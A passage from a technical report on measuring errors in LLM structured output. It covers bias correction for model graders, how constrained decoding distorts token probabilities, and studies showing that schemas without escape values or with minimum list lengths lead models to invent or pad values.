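Grading more outputs by machine would barely narrow the last interval, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. When errors are rare, a one percentage point difference in the false alarm rate changes the estimated error rate by more than a point. The evaluator should therefore spend most of the human effort on correct outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 100%, because its denominator is then close to zero.

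*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether comments by different reviewers matched, rather than to judgments about hallucinations. On 164 pairs of comments that people had labelled, GPT-5.4 correctly identified 61 of 70 matches and 91 of 94 non-matches. The researchers then used the model on 65,704 pairs and simulated new values for both accuracy rates 10,000 times to see how much the corrected result varied.

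### Combining human and machine grades

Prediction-powered inference corrects a large machine-graded set with a small human-graded sample, without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately:

```
true rate ≈ grader's rate on all outputs + (people's rate on the sample − grader's rate on the sample)
```

Suppose people grade 500 of the 10,000 invoice outputs, chosen at random, and find 15 wrong (3.0%). The grader flagged 34 of the same 500 (6.8%), compared with 6.0% of all 10,000. The estimated error rate is 6.0% + (3.0% − 6.8%) = 2.2%. This is below 3.0% because the sample had a higher share of flagged outputs than the full set, which suggests that it also had a higher share of errors.

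With this grader the adjustment goes too far, because most flags are false alarms. A tuned version, PPI++, scales it by a factor λ:

```
true rate ≈ people's rate on the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all outputs − grader's rate on the sample)
```

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and 0 ignores the grader. The best value here is about one-third, which gives 2.7%. If the true rate is 2.6%, the 500 human grades lead to these approximate margins of error:

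| Use of the 500 human grades | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| On their own | ±1.4 points |
| To estimate sensitivity and specificity for the correction formula | ±2.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.9 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±1.2 points |

Only the tuned method gives a more precise estimate than the 500 human grades alone, and its estimate is about as precise as one from 670 human grades. If the grader had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99.5%, the estimate would be about as precise as one from 2,000. A mediocre grader thus saves little human work when errors are rare. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they tested their correction formula with seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. For all seven, using the human labels directly was more precise than correcting the machine grades. On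 AlpacaEval, which is easier for the grader, the corrected machine grades were more precise.

The correction formula works even with a labelled set that contains extra errors, as long as the grader catches errors and passes correct outputs at the same rates in that set as in the outputs under audit. This is an advantage over prediction-powered inference, which in its usual form needs a random sample of those outputs. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on prediction-powered inference assumes that earlier results did not influence which items people label.

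### Graders that share the model's mistakes

Many people object to having a model grade outputs from its own family, partly because it might favour them. The evidence for such favouritism is mixed. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies that found it, but the preference may be correct if the family's answers are better. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong tendency for graders to fail their own family's answers less often. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found only a small preference for a model's own answers, and attributes its small size to the graders having the correct answer in front of them.

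Shared mistakes are a more serious problem, and using a grader from another company does not eliminate them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they come from the same developer or are highly accurate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model graders. Ten such graders provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, according to the design effect formula, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21). In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored these shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge.

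A panel of graders can still reduce the effect of one grader's quirks. To find errors that the whole panel shares, Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring the graders' accuracy on a small set of trusted examples. These examples should come from the system under audit. Suppose a grader catches 80% of another model's errors but only 50% of the invoice system's, because it misreads the same layouts as the invoice system. With 6% flagged and 96% specificity, the true rate would be 4.3%, not the 2.6% calculated from the 80% figure. Planted errors may not reveal the problem, because a person chose them and the grader may catch them easily.

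The most direct remedy is for people to check every flagged output and a random sample of the rest. In the invoice example, they would confirm about 210 of the 600 flags. If they also found 3 errors in a sample of 500 unflagged outputs, that would suggest about 56 missed errors among all 9,400 unflagged outputs, for a total error rate of 2.7%. The 95% interval is about 2.2% to 3.7%, due to uncertainty about the missed errors. This method takes 1,100 human checks, but it assumes nothing about the grader's sensitivity or specificity, and the company can correct the errors that people find.

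## What constrained decoding guarantees

Constrained decoding prevents most format errors, whereas audits and graders find errors after a model has made them. It also changes the probabilities of the outputs it still allows, including the wrong ones.

### From schema to permitted tokens

The software first translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building every valid output. In the grammar for the Northgate invoice, one rule allows the date to be a string or `null`, and another requires a string to begin and end with a quotation mark. Anthropic compiles the grammar the first time a developer uses a schema, which slows that request. It then keeps the compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use.

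As the model writes, a parser tracks which rules apply at the current position. After `"date": `, the output can continue only with a quotation mark or `null`. A token may hold part of a word, or the end of one value and the comma after it, so the software also has to track its position inside unfinished words. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small language for computer arithmetic. After the model writes "bv", three operators are still possible (bvand, bvlshr and bvor), and the next letter determines which one it is.

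Once the software knows which tokens are permitted, it masks the others and rescales the rest:

```
q(token) = p(token) / Z    if the token is permitted
q(token) = 0               if it is not
Z = sum of p over all permitted tokens
```

Here p is the model's own probability for the token, given the text so far. Suppose that at the start of the invoice total, the model gives 60% to 560, 10% to 540 and 30% to a quotation mark. The schema requires a number, so Z is 0.7. The probability of 560 rises to 86% and that of 540 rises to 14%, so the correct total is still six times as likely as the wrong one.

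### How masking distorts the probabilities

Masking preserves the ratios between the probabilities of permitted tokens within a single step, but it may not preserve the ratios between whole outputs. Özgü and colleagues show this with strings of five bits, adapting an example from earlier work. The grammar accepts 00000 and any string that starts with 1, which makes 17 valid strings out of 32. The model assigns all 32 the same probability, so a faithful method would produce each valid string with probability 1/17.

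Masking produces 00000 half the time. A valid string can start with 0 or 1, and the model picks each with probability 1/2. After a 0, the software blocks every 1, so the result is always 00000. The 16 strings that start with 1 each have probability 1/32.

The general formula for a complete valid output shows where the excess comes from:

```
q(output) = p(output) / (Z1 × Z2 × ... × Zn)
```

When the model generates 00000, the software blocks half of the probability at each of the last four steps, so rescaling doubles the string's probability four times, from 1/32 to 1/2. The software blocks nothing in strings that start with 1, so each stays at 1/32. Masking therefore favours outputs that begin in ways the model would often have continued with something invalid.

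The same distortion can produce invented dates. Suppose the schema allows `null` or a date in standard format, and the invoice has no date. Without a mask, the model would write "not stated" 50% of the time, `null` 40% and a made-up date 10%. Both "not stated" and the made-up date start with a quotation mark, which the software permits. After the quotation mark it permits only digits, so every output that would have become "not stated" becomes a date:

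| Output | Without a mask | With masking | Valid outputs only, rescaled once |
|---|---|---|---|
| `null` | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| A made-up date | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| "not stated" | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The result also depends on how the model splits text into tokens. If a single token contained both the quotation mark and the letter n, the software would block that token at the first step, and masking would give the figures in the last column.

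### Sampling from the exact distribution

The last column is the exact conditional distribution, which is what a developer would get by letting the model write freely and discarding every invalid output:

```
P(output | valid) = p(output) / (total p of all valid outputs)
```

The probability of every valid output rises by the same factor, 32/17 in the five-bit example, so their relative probabilities stay the same. To generate from this distribution token by token, the software would have to multiply each permitted token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing without constraints, would then finish with a valid output. For the five-bit strings, that chance is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. The weights for the first bit are then 1/2 × 1/16 and 1/2 × 1, which rescale to the correct probabilities, 1/17 and 16/17. For a real schema, the calculation would have to cover far too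 many possible continuations.

Rejection sampling, which discards invalid outputs, gives the exact distribution but can be very slow. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), only 2 of Llama-3.1-8B's 500 attempts to write test files for the SQLite database program fitted the grammar.

Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates the chance that a partial output will finish as a valid one. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts with estimates that are too high and lowers them whenever a sample reaches an invalid continuation. With enough samples it reaches the exact distribution, but it can take thousands of samples to begin converging. On the SQLite task, 100 samples from ASAp were further from the exact distribution than plain masking was.

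Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues instead start from a masked output and revise it repeatedly. At each step, their method keeps a random portion of the beginning, generates a new ending with masking, and then decides whether to accept the new version. It accepts with this probability, or always if the ratio is above 1:

```
[p(new) × q(old given new)] / [p(old) × q(new given old)]
```

The second factor in each bracket is the chance of proposing one version when the current version is the other. In the five-bit example, suppose each revision is generated from scratch. A move from 00000 to 10110 has a ratio of (1/2) / (1/32) = 16, so the method always accepts it. It accepts the reverse move only one time in 16, which cancels out the excess of 00000. Every intermediate version is valid, and the distribution gets closer to the exact one with each step, but each step requires another generation.

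Özgü and colleagues move most of the computation to a single training stage. They sample 1,000 unconstrained outputs from the model for a grammar and train a small program to predict, from the parser's position and the next token, whether an output will be valid. During generation, they multiply each permitted token's probability by this prediction. On 11 of 14 grammars for bit arithmetic, a small neural network came closer than masking to the exact distribution. It took 3.6 seconds per output, versus 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. On four database queries the results were more mixed, and plain masking was best on one.

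None of these methods checks the facts. If the model prefers 540 to 560 for the Northgate total, exact sampling faithfully preserves that preference.

### What the guarantee covers

When generation finishes normally, constrained decoding guarantees an output that fits the grammar. If the grammar differs from the developer's schema, the output may still break the schema.

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, tested how often this happens. They collected 9,558 schemas from sources such as GitHub and the configuration files of Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of computers. They then ran six constrained-decoding systems and recorded whether each one accepted a schema and whether the resulting output was valid. These are the results for GitHub schemas with 30 to 100 fields, leaving out Gemini, which supported fewer than 1% of them:

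| System | Accepted the schema | Produced a valid output | Valid, of accepted schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100% | 38% | 38% |
| Guidance | 79% | 69% | 87% |
| llama.cpp | 77% | 57% | 74% |
| XGrammar | 79% | 52% | 66% |
| Outlines | 72% | 29% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 13% | 12% | 92% |

OpenAI's system rejected most schemas but was reliable on the rest, so it looks excellent or poor depending on the column. It accepted 89% of the simpler schemas for calling functions and produced valid outputs for all the ones it accepted. The third column is not a fair comparison because OpenAI ran its own model while the open-source systems used a very small one. Timeouts also counted as failures, which explains much of Outlines' low score. The figures are from early 2025, too old to describe current versions, but a buyer who hears "100% valid" should still ask what share of real schemas the system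 accepts.

Geng and colleagues also ran the open-source systems on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of examples marked valid or invalid. XGrammar let through at least one invalid example in 38 categories, and Guidance in one. Llama.cpp blocked valid examples in 18 categories, and Outlines in 16. An evaluator can easily overlook this second fault because the outputs still fit the schema, but the blocked value may have been the correct one.

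A developer can instead let the model write freely, check the result against the full schema and send any errors back for another attempt. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* (2025) reports that this approach handled 95% of 9,558 real-world schemas, while popular constrained-decoding systems handled as few as 50%. The approach typically added one to three seconds per schema. Part of the gap is unavoidable because the grammars these systems use cannot express every rule in a schema. For example, they cannot express a rule that all items in a list must be different, which requires comparing each item with all the others.

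The two approaches can also be combined. Anthropic's service does not enforce minimum values and returns an error if a developer sends it a schema containing one. Most of the company's programming libraries remove such a rule before sending the schema and add it to the field's description, so a total that the original schema requires to be at least zero could still come back as −560. Some of these libraries then check the response against the original schema.

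Anthropic also limits each request to 16 fields with more than one permitted type, such as string or `null`, and 24 fields that the model can leave out. A company with a large invoice form may therefore have to split it into several requests or stop allowing `null` in some fields.

Refusals and outputs cut off at the length limit can break the schema. Anthropic marks each with its own stop reason, but a refusal arrives with status code 200, which normally means success, so a program that checks only the status code will treat it as a normal answer. If an audit of 10,000 invoices produced 30 truncated outputs and 10 refusals, the format would be valid for 100% of normally completed outputs but possibly for only 99.6% of invoices.

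Even when constrained decoding guarantees a valid format, the content can be wrong. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested whether models called the right software function with the right arguments. Enforcing the schema raised the share of Qwen3-8B's calls with a valid format from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced calls with a valid format every time, and enforcement did not change their accuracy.

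### Citations from a closed list

A schema can prevent one kind of hallucination outright. If the developer lists the identifiers of real documents as the only permitted values, the model cannot cite a document that does not exist. For a legal question with three cases found by a search, the field could be:

```
"source": {"type": ["string", "null"],
           "enum": ["case_014", "case_027", "case_033", null]}
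```

A model restricted to a closed list of cases can still choose the wrong one. In the tenancy example, the cited case did not support the claim, but a closed list containing that case would have allowed the citation. On HalluHard's research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search cited sources that did not support its claims far more often than it gave faulty references, and a closed list addresses only the faulty references.

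The list should also include `null`, because otherwise the model has to cite something even when none of the documents is relevant.

OpenAI allows only 1,000 listed values per schema, so a publisher's whole library will not fit, and the developer has to list only the documents retrieved for each question. But each new list is a new schema, which delays the answer while the service processes it. Fixed labels such as doc_1 to doc_20 avoid the delay but weaken the guarantee, because the model can still cite doc_17 when a search returns only 12 documents.

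Anthropic warns that a value listed in the schema may come back with different capitalization, so identifiers should not differ only in capitalization. Anthropic's citations feature, which links passages of an answer to source text, does not work with its JSON output feature.

### Does enforcing a format reduce accuracy?

Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding makes answers worse. A fair test has to separate the effect of asking for JSON in the prompt from the effect of enforcing it during decoding.

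In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) compared free text, a prompt that requests a format, and the same prompt with masking. They tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems in four formats, a total of 72 combinations. Accuracy fell significantly in 39 combinations, and in 36 of these it fell even without masking. Masking contributed to the loss in 15 and was the only cause in 3. On average, the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points and masking lowered it by another 1.6.

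Some effects were larger than these averages. For mathematics in JSON, the models lost about 7 points on average without masking and about 11 with it. The smallest model, SmolLM3-3B, lost 11.9 points without masking and 22.8 with it.

Verma puts most of the loss in the decoder. The test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with five runs per model. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

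| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |

Requesting JSON helped two of the models. Enforcing it then lowered scores by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points, although Verma considers the 4.4-point drop noisy. Geng and colleagues got the opposite result for Llama-3.1-8B on the same type of problem. Its accuracy was 80.1% without enforcement and between 81.6% and 83.8% with four enforcement systems.

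Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, found that masking did no harm when the prompt and the expected format were the same with and without it. On GSM8K, masking raised the accuracy of all nine models they tested in JSON, by 0.4 to 86.7 points. Gemma2-9B gained the most, rising from 0% to 86.7%. Masking made its output parseable rather than improving its arithmetic. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the JSON could not be parsed, and only 0.2% of Gemma2-9B's unconstrained outputs could be parsed.

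Dividing accuracy by the share of outputs that parsed shows how much of the gain comes from format alone:

| Model | Correct, not enforced | Parsed, not enforced | Correct, of parsed | Correct, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 42.1% | 58.7% | 72% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.3% | 96.7% | 88% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.7% | 62.6% | 91% | 90.9% |

The last two columns are within two points of each other for seven of the eight models with enough parsed outputs to compare. Enforcement made more outputs readable but apparently had little effect on the quality of the answers.

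Rules about the content helped more. One task asked for the last letter of each of four names, and Nguyen and colleagues used a rule that limited the answer to exactly four letters. For the names Camilo, Becky, Eliza and Rebecca, a model without the rule correctly listed o, y, a and a but then answered "oya", while with the rule it answered "oyaa". The rule raised Llama3-8B's accuracy on this task by 17.4 points in one set-up. Such a rule works only when the developer knows something about the answer in advance.

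### Why the results differ

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that masking cannot lower the chance of a correct answer, provided that the schema permits that answer and the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same. The proof applies the formula for a complete output to the correct answer. Each Z is at most 1, so dividing by the Z values cannot lower the probability. When the software always takes the most probable token and the model would have written a valid correct answer without the mask, the mask blocks none of the model's choices and the output stays the same.

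The formula holds for every valid output, including any reasoning written inside the JSON. So masking can reduce the expected number of correct answers only if the grader gives credit for outputs that break the schema. Different grading rules probably explain much of the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues gave no credit for such outputs, while *The Format Tax* recovered answers from them by searching the text or having another model judge it. The strict rule suits a company whose software would reject the output, and the lenient rule is better for measuring whether the model can solve the problem.

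The same reasoning narrows down the causes of the 25-point drop that Verma reports for Llama-3.1-8B, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Either about 25 of the 80.5 points in the "JSON requested" column came from outputs that the grammar would have blocked, or the software blocked outputs it should have allowed. The first explanation could fit outputs like those Nguyen and colleagues describe, in which a model works through the problem in ordinary text and adds the JSON at the end. Enforcement blocks that text, and if the schema has no field for reasoning, the model has to answer immediately.

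Geng and colleagues gave their models a reasoning field before the answer. In the chapter on the experiment, Verma does not specify whether the schema had one. A missing field may not be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B got 93.9% with the same schema, which would be surprising if the model could not reason before answering.

The difficulty of the task could matter too. *The Format Tax* used competition mathematics, which needs longer reasoning than school problems. When the models answered in free text first and reformatted the answer in a second request, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened in 2. A developer can also separate the reasoning from the formatting by using a model's built-in thinking mode. Anthropic recommends this over a field for step-by-step reasoning, because such a field may trigger a refusal.

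Most of the models in these experiments are small and much less capable than the best current models. Among the newer commercial models in *The Format Tax*, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format, and enforcing JSON did not hurt them. GPT-5.4 nano also did well in JSON, but its accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points with enforced XML because it wrote placeholders instead of solving the problems. *The Format Tax* also predicts smaller effects on simple extraction, so its results are weak evidence about reading invoices.

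A company can answer the question for its own system by running the same prompt on the same invoices with and without schema enforcement. It should count unreadable outputs separately from wrong values and record how many outputs reached the length limit.

### The proof and wrong answers

The proof concerns correct answers only, but masking raises the probability of wrong valid answers by the same mechanism. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of giving the correct date on an invoice, a 20% chance of giving a wrong one and a 30% chance of abstaining. If the schema does not permit abstention and the mask removes it in a single step, Z is 0.7:

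| Outcome | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 0.50 / 0.70 = 71% |
| Wrong | 20% | 0.20 / 0.70 = 29% |
| Abstains | 30% | 0% |

Accuracy rises by 21 points, which is consistent with the proof, but the rate of wrong dates also rises by 9 points. Both rise because the mask turns abstentions into answers. The model is no better at reading dates, since 71% of the dates it gives are correct both before and after the mask is applied.

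Whether that is an improvement depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Ordinary marking, with no penalty for errors, gives 50 points per 100 invoices before masking and 71 after. With the three-point penalty per error that Kalai and colleagues propose for a 75% confidence threshold, the score falls from −10 to −14.

Masking over several steps can make wrong answers more likely without making correct ones more likely. In the earlier example of the undated invoice, the schema permitted `null`, so the proof applied. The chance of `null` stayed at 40%, but the chance of a made-up date rose from 10% to 60%. Nguyen and colleagues would measure no loss of accuracy here, because "not stated" did not fit the schema and would have counted as wrong anyway.

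If the schema does not permit `null`, the proof no longer covers an undated invoice, because the software blocks the correct answer and reduces its probability to zero.

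## Testing whether a schema causes invented values

A company whose schema does not permit `null` needs to know how often its model will invent a date for an undated invoice, and whether the model would also invent one when asked in ordinary prose. An evaluator can measure both by changing the schema and keeping everything else the same.

### A test procedure

Suppose the company adds a required field for payment terms to its invoice schema:

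```
"payment_terms": {"type": "string",
                  "enum": ["14 days", "30 days", "60 days"]}
```

Some suppliers don't print their terms, and the field has no value for that case. The evaluator starts by listing every required field that has no value for missing information, and every list with a minimum length. A short program can do this, but it should read the schema that reaches the model, because libraries can change it. For example, when Anthropic's Java library builds a schema from the developer's code, it marks every field as required, even those the developer marked as optional.

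The test needs invoices that certainly don't contain the answer. The evaluator can take 100 real invoices that state their payment terms and delete the terms. A person should check that nothing else on the page reveals them, such as a due date 30 days after the invoice date. The unedited invoices serve as controls, because without them a system that always returned `null` would get a perfect score.

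The system then processes both sets in three ways: with the question in prose, with a schema that has an escape value, and with a schema that has none. If the product uses constrained decoding, the schema versions should use it too, because a model that is merely asked for JSON can still refuse in prose. The results for the edited invoices might look like this:

| Outcome, 100 invoices without terms | Prose | Escape value | No escape value |
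|---|---|---|---|
| Invents terms | 4 | 6 | 95 |
| Reports that the terms are missing | 96 | 93 | 0 |
| Breaks the format | not applicable | 1 | 5 |

The schema's missing escape value clearly caused the invented terms here. If the model had invented terms for 90 of the invoices when answering in prose, the schema would explain very little, and the company would need a better model or prompt.

Outputs in a broken format need their own row because the format error can hide a right answer or a refusal. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, found that GPT-4o solved 95.7% of a set of school mathematics problems, but none of its outputs was usable because it had wrapped every JSON object in formatting marks that the receiving program could not read.

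On the control invoices, the evaluator counts correct terms, wrong terms and unnecessary `null` values. Two benchmarks named *ExtractBench* treat unnecessary `null` values differently. *ExtractBench* from February 2026 reports omissions separately from invented values. *ExtractBench* from July 2026 gives credit for a correct `null`, but deducts the same amount for an unnecessary `null` as for an invented value. Its score therefore doesn't distinguish between the two errors, although an invented value is usually worse for an accounts department.

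The test invoices all lack terms, so the evaluator also has to find out what share of real invoices lack them. If 8% do, the schema without an escape value would put invented terms on 7.6% of all invoices (0.08 × 95%), compared with about 0.5% for the other schema. If the escape value also leads to an unnecessary `null` on 3% of the invoices that do state their terms, a clerk would have to look up the terms on another 2.8% of all invoices, which most companies would probably accept.

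### PhantomFill

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested 13 models in this way. The main inputs were 40 social media posts with their like and reply counts, but without the replies themselves. The models had to describe how people were reacting. Any specific description was an invention, so a program could grade the JSON outputs without an answer key. A language model graded the prose outputs and agreed with a second model grader 93% of the time (kappa 0.61).

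The strict schema required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote. The other schema also allowed "insufficient_evidence" or `null`. The figures are the percentages of outputs with invented reactions, usually from 40 trials:

| Model | Prose | Escape value | No escape value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
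| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100 | 98–100 | 100 |

The difference is clearest for GPT-5.5, which invented a reaction in 1 of 40 prose answers and in every answer where the schema left it no alternative. The 95% intervals, 0% to 13% and 91% to 100%, are far apart, so the small sample is not a problem for this comparison.

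The schema made less difference to the nine open-weight models, because on average they already invented reactions in 91% of their prose answers. Most of them also ignored the escape value. Gemma 4 26B was an exception, inventing nothing in 40% of trials, so Usman's summary that all nine ignored it is too strong. The paper's general claim that the form itself causes hallucination rests mainly on GPT-5.5's results, though a few other models, such as Gemma 4 E4B, showed smaller increases.

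Usman then repeated the test on five of the open-weight models with constrained decoding, which prevented them from refusing in prose. They invented reactions in 98% to 100% of trials without an escape value, and in all 200 trials with one. They used the escape value 12 times in the field for how controversial the post was, but never for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. Usman interprets this as a reluctance to give up an answer. A simpler explanation is that, after the label "sentiment", small models assign a higher probability to a word like "positive" than to "insufficient_evidence".

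Two of the Claude models have low figures mostly because they broke the required format. Without an escape value, Haiku refused all 40 times and explained in prose why it could not fill in the fields honestly. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. Usman did not test the Claude models with constrained decoding, which would have blocked such explanations, so Haiku's 0% doesn't show what it would write in a product that enforces the schema.

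Telling models not to infer sentiment did not reliably stop them from inventing values. In an earlier version of the task, the instruction cut inventions in prose from 39% to 4%. With the strict schema, it made no difference for four of six models, including GPT-5.5, although Usman ran only ten trials per model. It worked completely for Phi-4, which returned `null` in every field.

### Support tickets and the limits of the test

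PhantomFill's other inputs were 20 customer support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 again invented nothing when it answered in prose or when the schema had an escape value. When the schema had no escape value, it invented the customer's sentiment, which it had to choose from a fixed list, on all 20 tickets. It invented complaints on only three tickets and never invented a quote, writing "no quote available" instead.

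Usman concludes that fields with a fixed list of values are the most dangerous, because they leave no room for a disclaimer as a text field does. That seems plausible, but the 100% figure depends on whether an inferred sentiment counts as invented. GPT-5.5 called one customer "frustrated" when the ticket had high priority and three earlier contacts, which some readers would consider a reasonable inference. If the sentiment field did not count, GPT-5.5 would have failed on at most 3 of the 20 tickets.

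The three Claude models invented nothing on the tickets. Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose to fill in the strict schema. Opus returned a JSON object of its own design, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason, which a program can read. When the ticket included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so the Claude models were not simply refusing difficult forms.

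The study has one author, covers two tasks in English and uses artificial inputs. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.5 and the Claude models, which Usman ran through their vendors' command-line tools. Those tools may add hidden instructions. Results varied greatly between the tasks: Sonnet invented reactions to 90% of the posts but nothing about the customers. PhantomFill is strong evidence that a schema can make a model invent values it would otherwise leave out, but its percentages can't be used to predict how often the invoice system will invent payment terms.

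### Lists with a minimum length

A schema can also require a minimum number of entries in a list, using the JSON Schema keyword `minItems`. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, tested what models do when a document contains fewer items than the schema requires. They registered their plan in advance and used 558 real documents, including emails, receipts and job advertisements, each containing zero to six of the requested items. The main test covered eight open-weight models.

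One email contained a single request, about how to divide someone's time for a cost allocation. The prompt asked for all the requests and included a schema with a minimum of three. Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, the sentence after it and "Thanks, Alan".

Some documents had fewer items than the minimum being tested, which was three or five. When the schema did not show the minimum, 34.5% of the lists extracted from these documents were too long because of ordinary extraction errors. When the schema showed it, 55.4% were too long. The control conditions support the conclusion that the minimum caused the increase. Showing a maximum in the same place hardly changed the share (35.7%), and showing a minimum did not lengthen lists when the document already had enough items.

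Receipts had the largest increase, at 31.2 percentage points. Given a receipt for a single item, Qwen3.5-9B added "SUB TOTAL" and "GRAND TOTAL" to reach the required three entries. Most of the extra entries in the study were real text of this sort, so 46.6% of them passed a check that the entry occurs in the document. The same check would have rejected about a fifth of the correct entries, partly because some tasks asked for a summary instead of copied text.

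A model that pads a list is arguably following the schema. Barali and Paudel count padding as a failure because the instruction to list everything refers to a particular document, whereas a developer writes the schema before seeing any documents. This argument hardly matters for an accounting system, since a subtotal recorded as a purchase is wrong whether or not the model followed the schema.

### Remedies for padded lists

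Barali and Paudel tried several changes to the request. For documents that contained true items, the last column gives the share that the model left out.

| Request | Lists that are too long | True items missed |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| Maximum shown in the schema | 35.7% | 20.9% |
| "Up to" three or five items, in the instruction only | 42.7% | 20.0% |
| Minimum shown in the schema | 55.4% | 18.2% |
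| Minimum shown, plus a line saying that fewer items are fine | 31.0% | 24.3% |
| Minimum enforced by constrained decoding | 90.1% | 8.6% |
| Minimum enforced, with "N/A" as a permitted entry | 51.0% | 13.6% |

The line saying that fewer items are fine cancelled the effect of the minimum on average, but the models then missed more true items. The line also worked unevenly across models. With it, Qwen3.5-27B still produced overly long lists 42.2% of the time, compared with 23.1% when it saw no minimum.

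Enforcing the minimum almost guarantees padding, because the software blocks shorter lists. Permitting "N/A" gave the models a truthful way to reach the minimum, but they still padded half the lists. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, rarely used "N/A" and padded 89.6% of its lists.

Many software libraries send the validation error back to the model. This helps with malformed JSON but made the results much worse here. A list shorter than the minimum may be correct, and the error message prompts the model to lengthen it. For Qwen3.5-9B, 10.0% of these lists were too long at first and 69.0% were too long after one retry. Kimi K3's share went up slightly more, from 14.0% to 78.3%.

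Reasoning before answering did not help either. With its thinking mode on, Qwen3.5-9B padded between 81% and 83% of its lists when it saw a minimum, up from between 43% and 47%. In nearly nine out of ten padded outputs, the reasoning text mentioned that the document had too few items.

Minimums of three or five are rare in practice. Barali and Paudel examined the real-world schemas that Geng and colleagues collected and found that only 0.3% required two or more entries in a list of text values or objects. Including those, 7.7% required at least one entry, which can lead models to invent one when there is nothing to list. On 105 documents with no true items, the models returned at least one entry 34.9% of the time without a minimum, 42.3% when the schema showed a minimum of one, and 82.4% when constrained decoding enforced it. Permitting "N/A" lowered the rate under enforcement to 30.0%.

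The study included no closed models, such as those from OpenAI or Anthropic. Barali and Paudel suggest these may pad less, because GPT-5.5 invented complaints on only 3 of PhantomFill's 20 tickets. Size alone does not seem to prevent padding, since much larger open-weight models such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K3 also lengthened their lists.

### The Structured Output Benchmark

Both experiments concern information missing from the input. The Structured Output Benchmark, published in April 2026, covers the more common case in which the source contains the answer. The best model got 83.0% of values exactly right on ordinary text, 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. On ordinary text, most models' outputs fitted the schema at least 95% of the time, but compliance ranged from 75% to 99.5% on scanned documents and from 54% to 99% on meetings.

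Singh and colleagues call the gap between schema compliance and correct values "structured-output hallucination", but their scoring doesn't justify applying that term to the whole gap. It marks synonyms as wrong. It also compares lists position by position, so a model that returns the right names in a different order can get no credit for them.

Such rules can change how many errors are counted. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) ignored differences in capitalization, spacing and punctuation, and 10 of 23 apparent errors disappeared. *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, also standardizes values before comparing them, then pairs each list entry with the most similar one in the answer key, regardless of order.

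Singh and colleagues also report a score that gives partial credit for shared words. The best results are 88.7% for text, 83.7% for scanned documents and 46.4% for meetings. But this score is too generous to some real errors. It would give 57% to the target age of "25 to 35" that a model returned instead of "15 to 35 years". To find the true rate of wrong values, someone would have to grade a sample of the mismatches by hand.

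The answer key may also favour Gemini 2.5 Flash, which drafted answers that human reviewers then accepted or edited. Exact matching gives higher scores to models that word their answers the same way as the key. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first on the meetings, where answers can be worded in many ways. The results table also includes Interfaze-Beta, a model from the authors' own company. It came sixth overall, which doesn't suggest bias in its favour, but one of the paper's eight key findings is about it.

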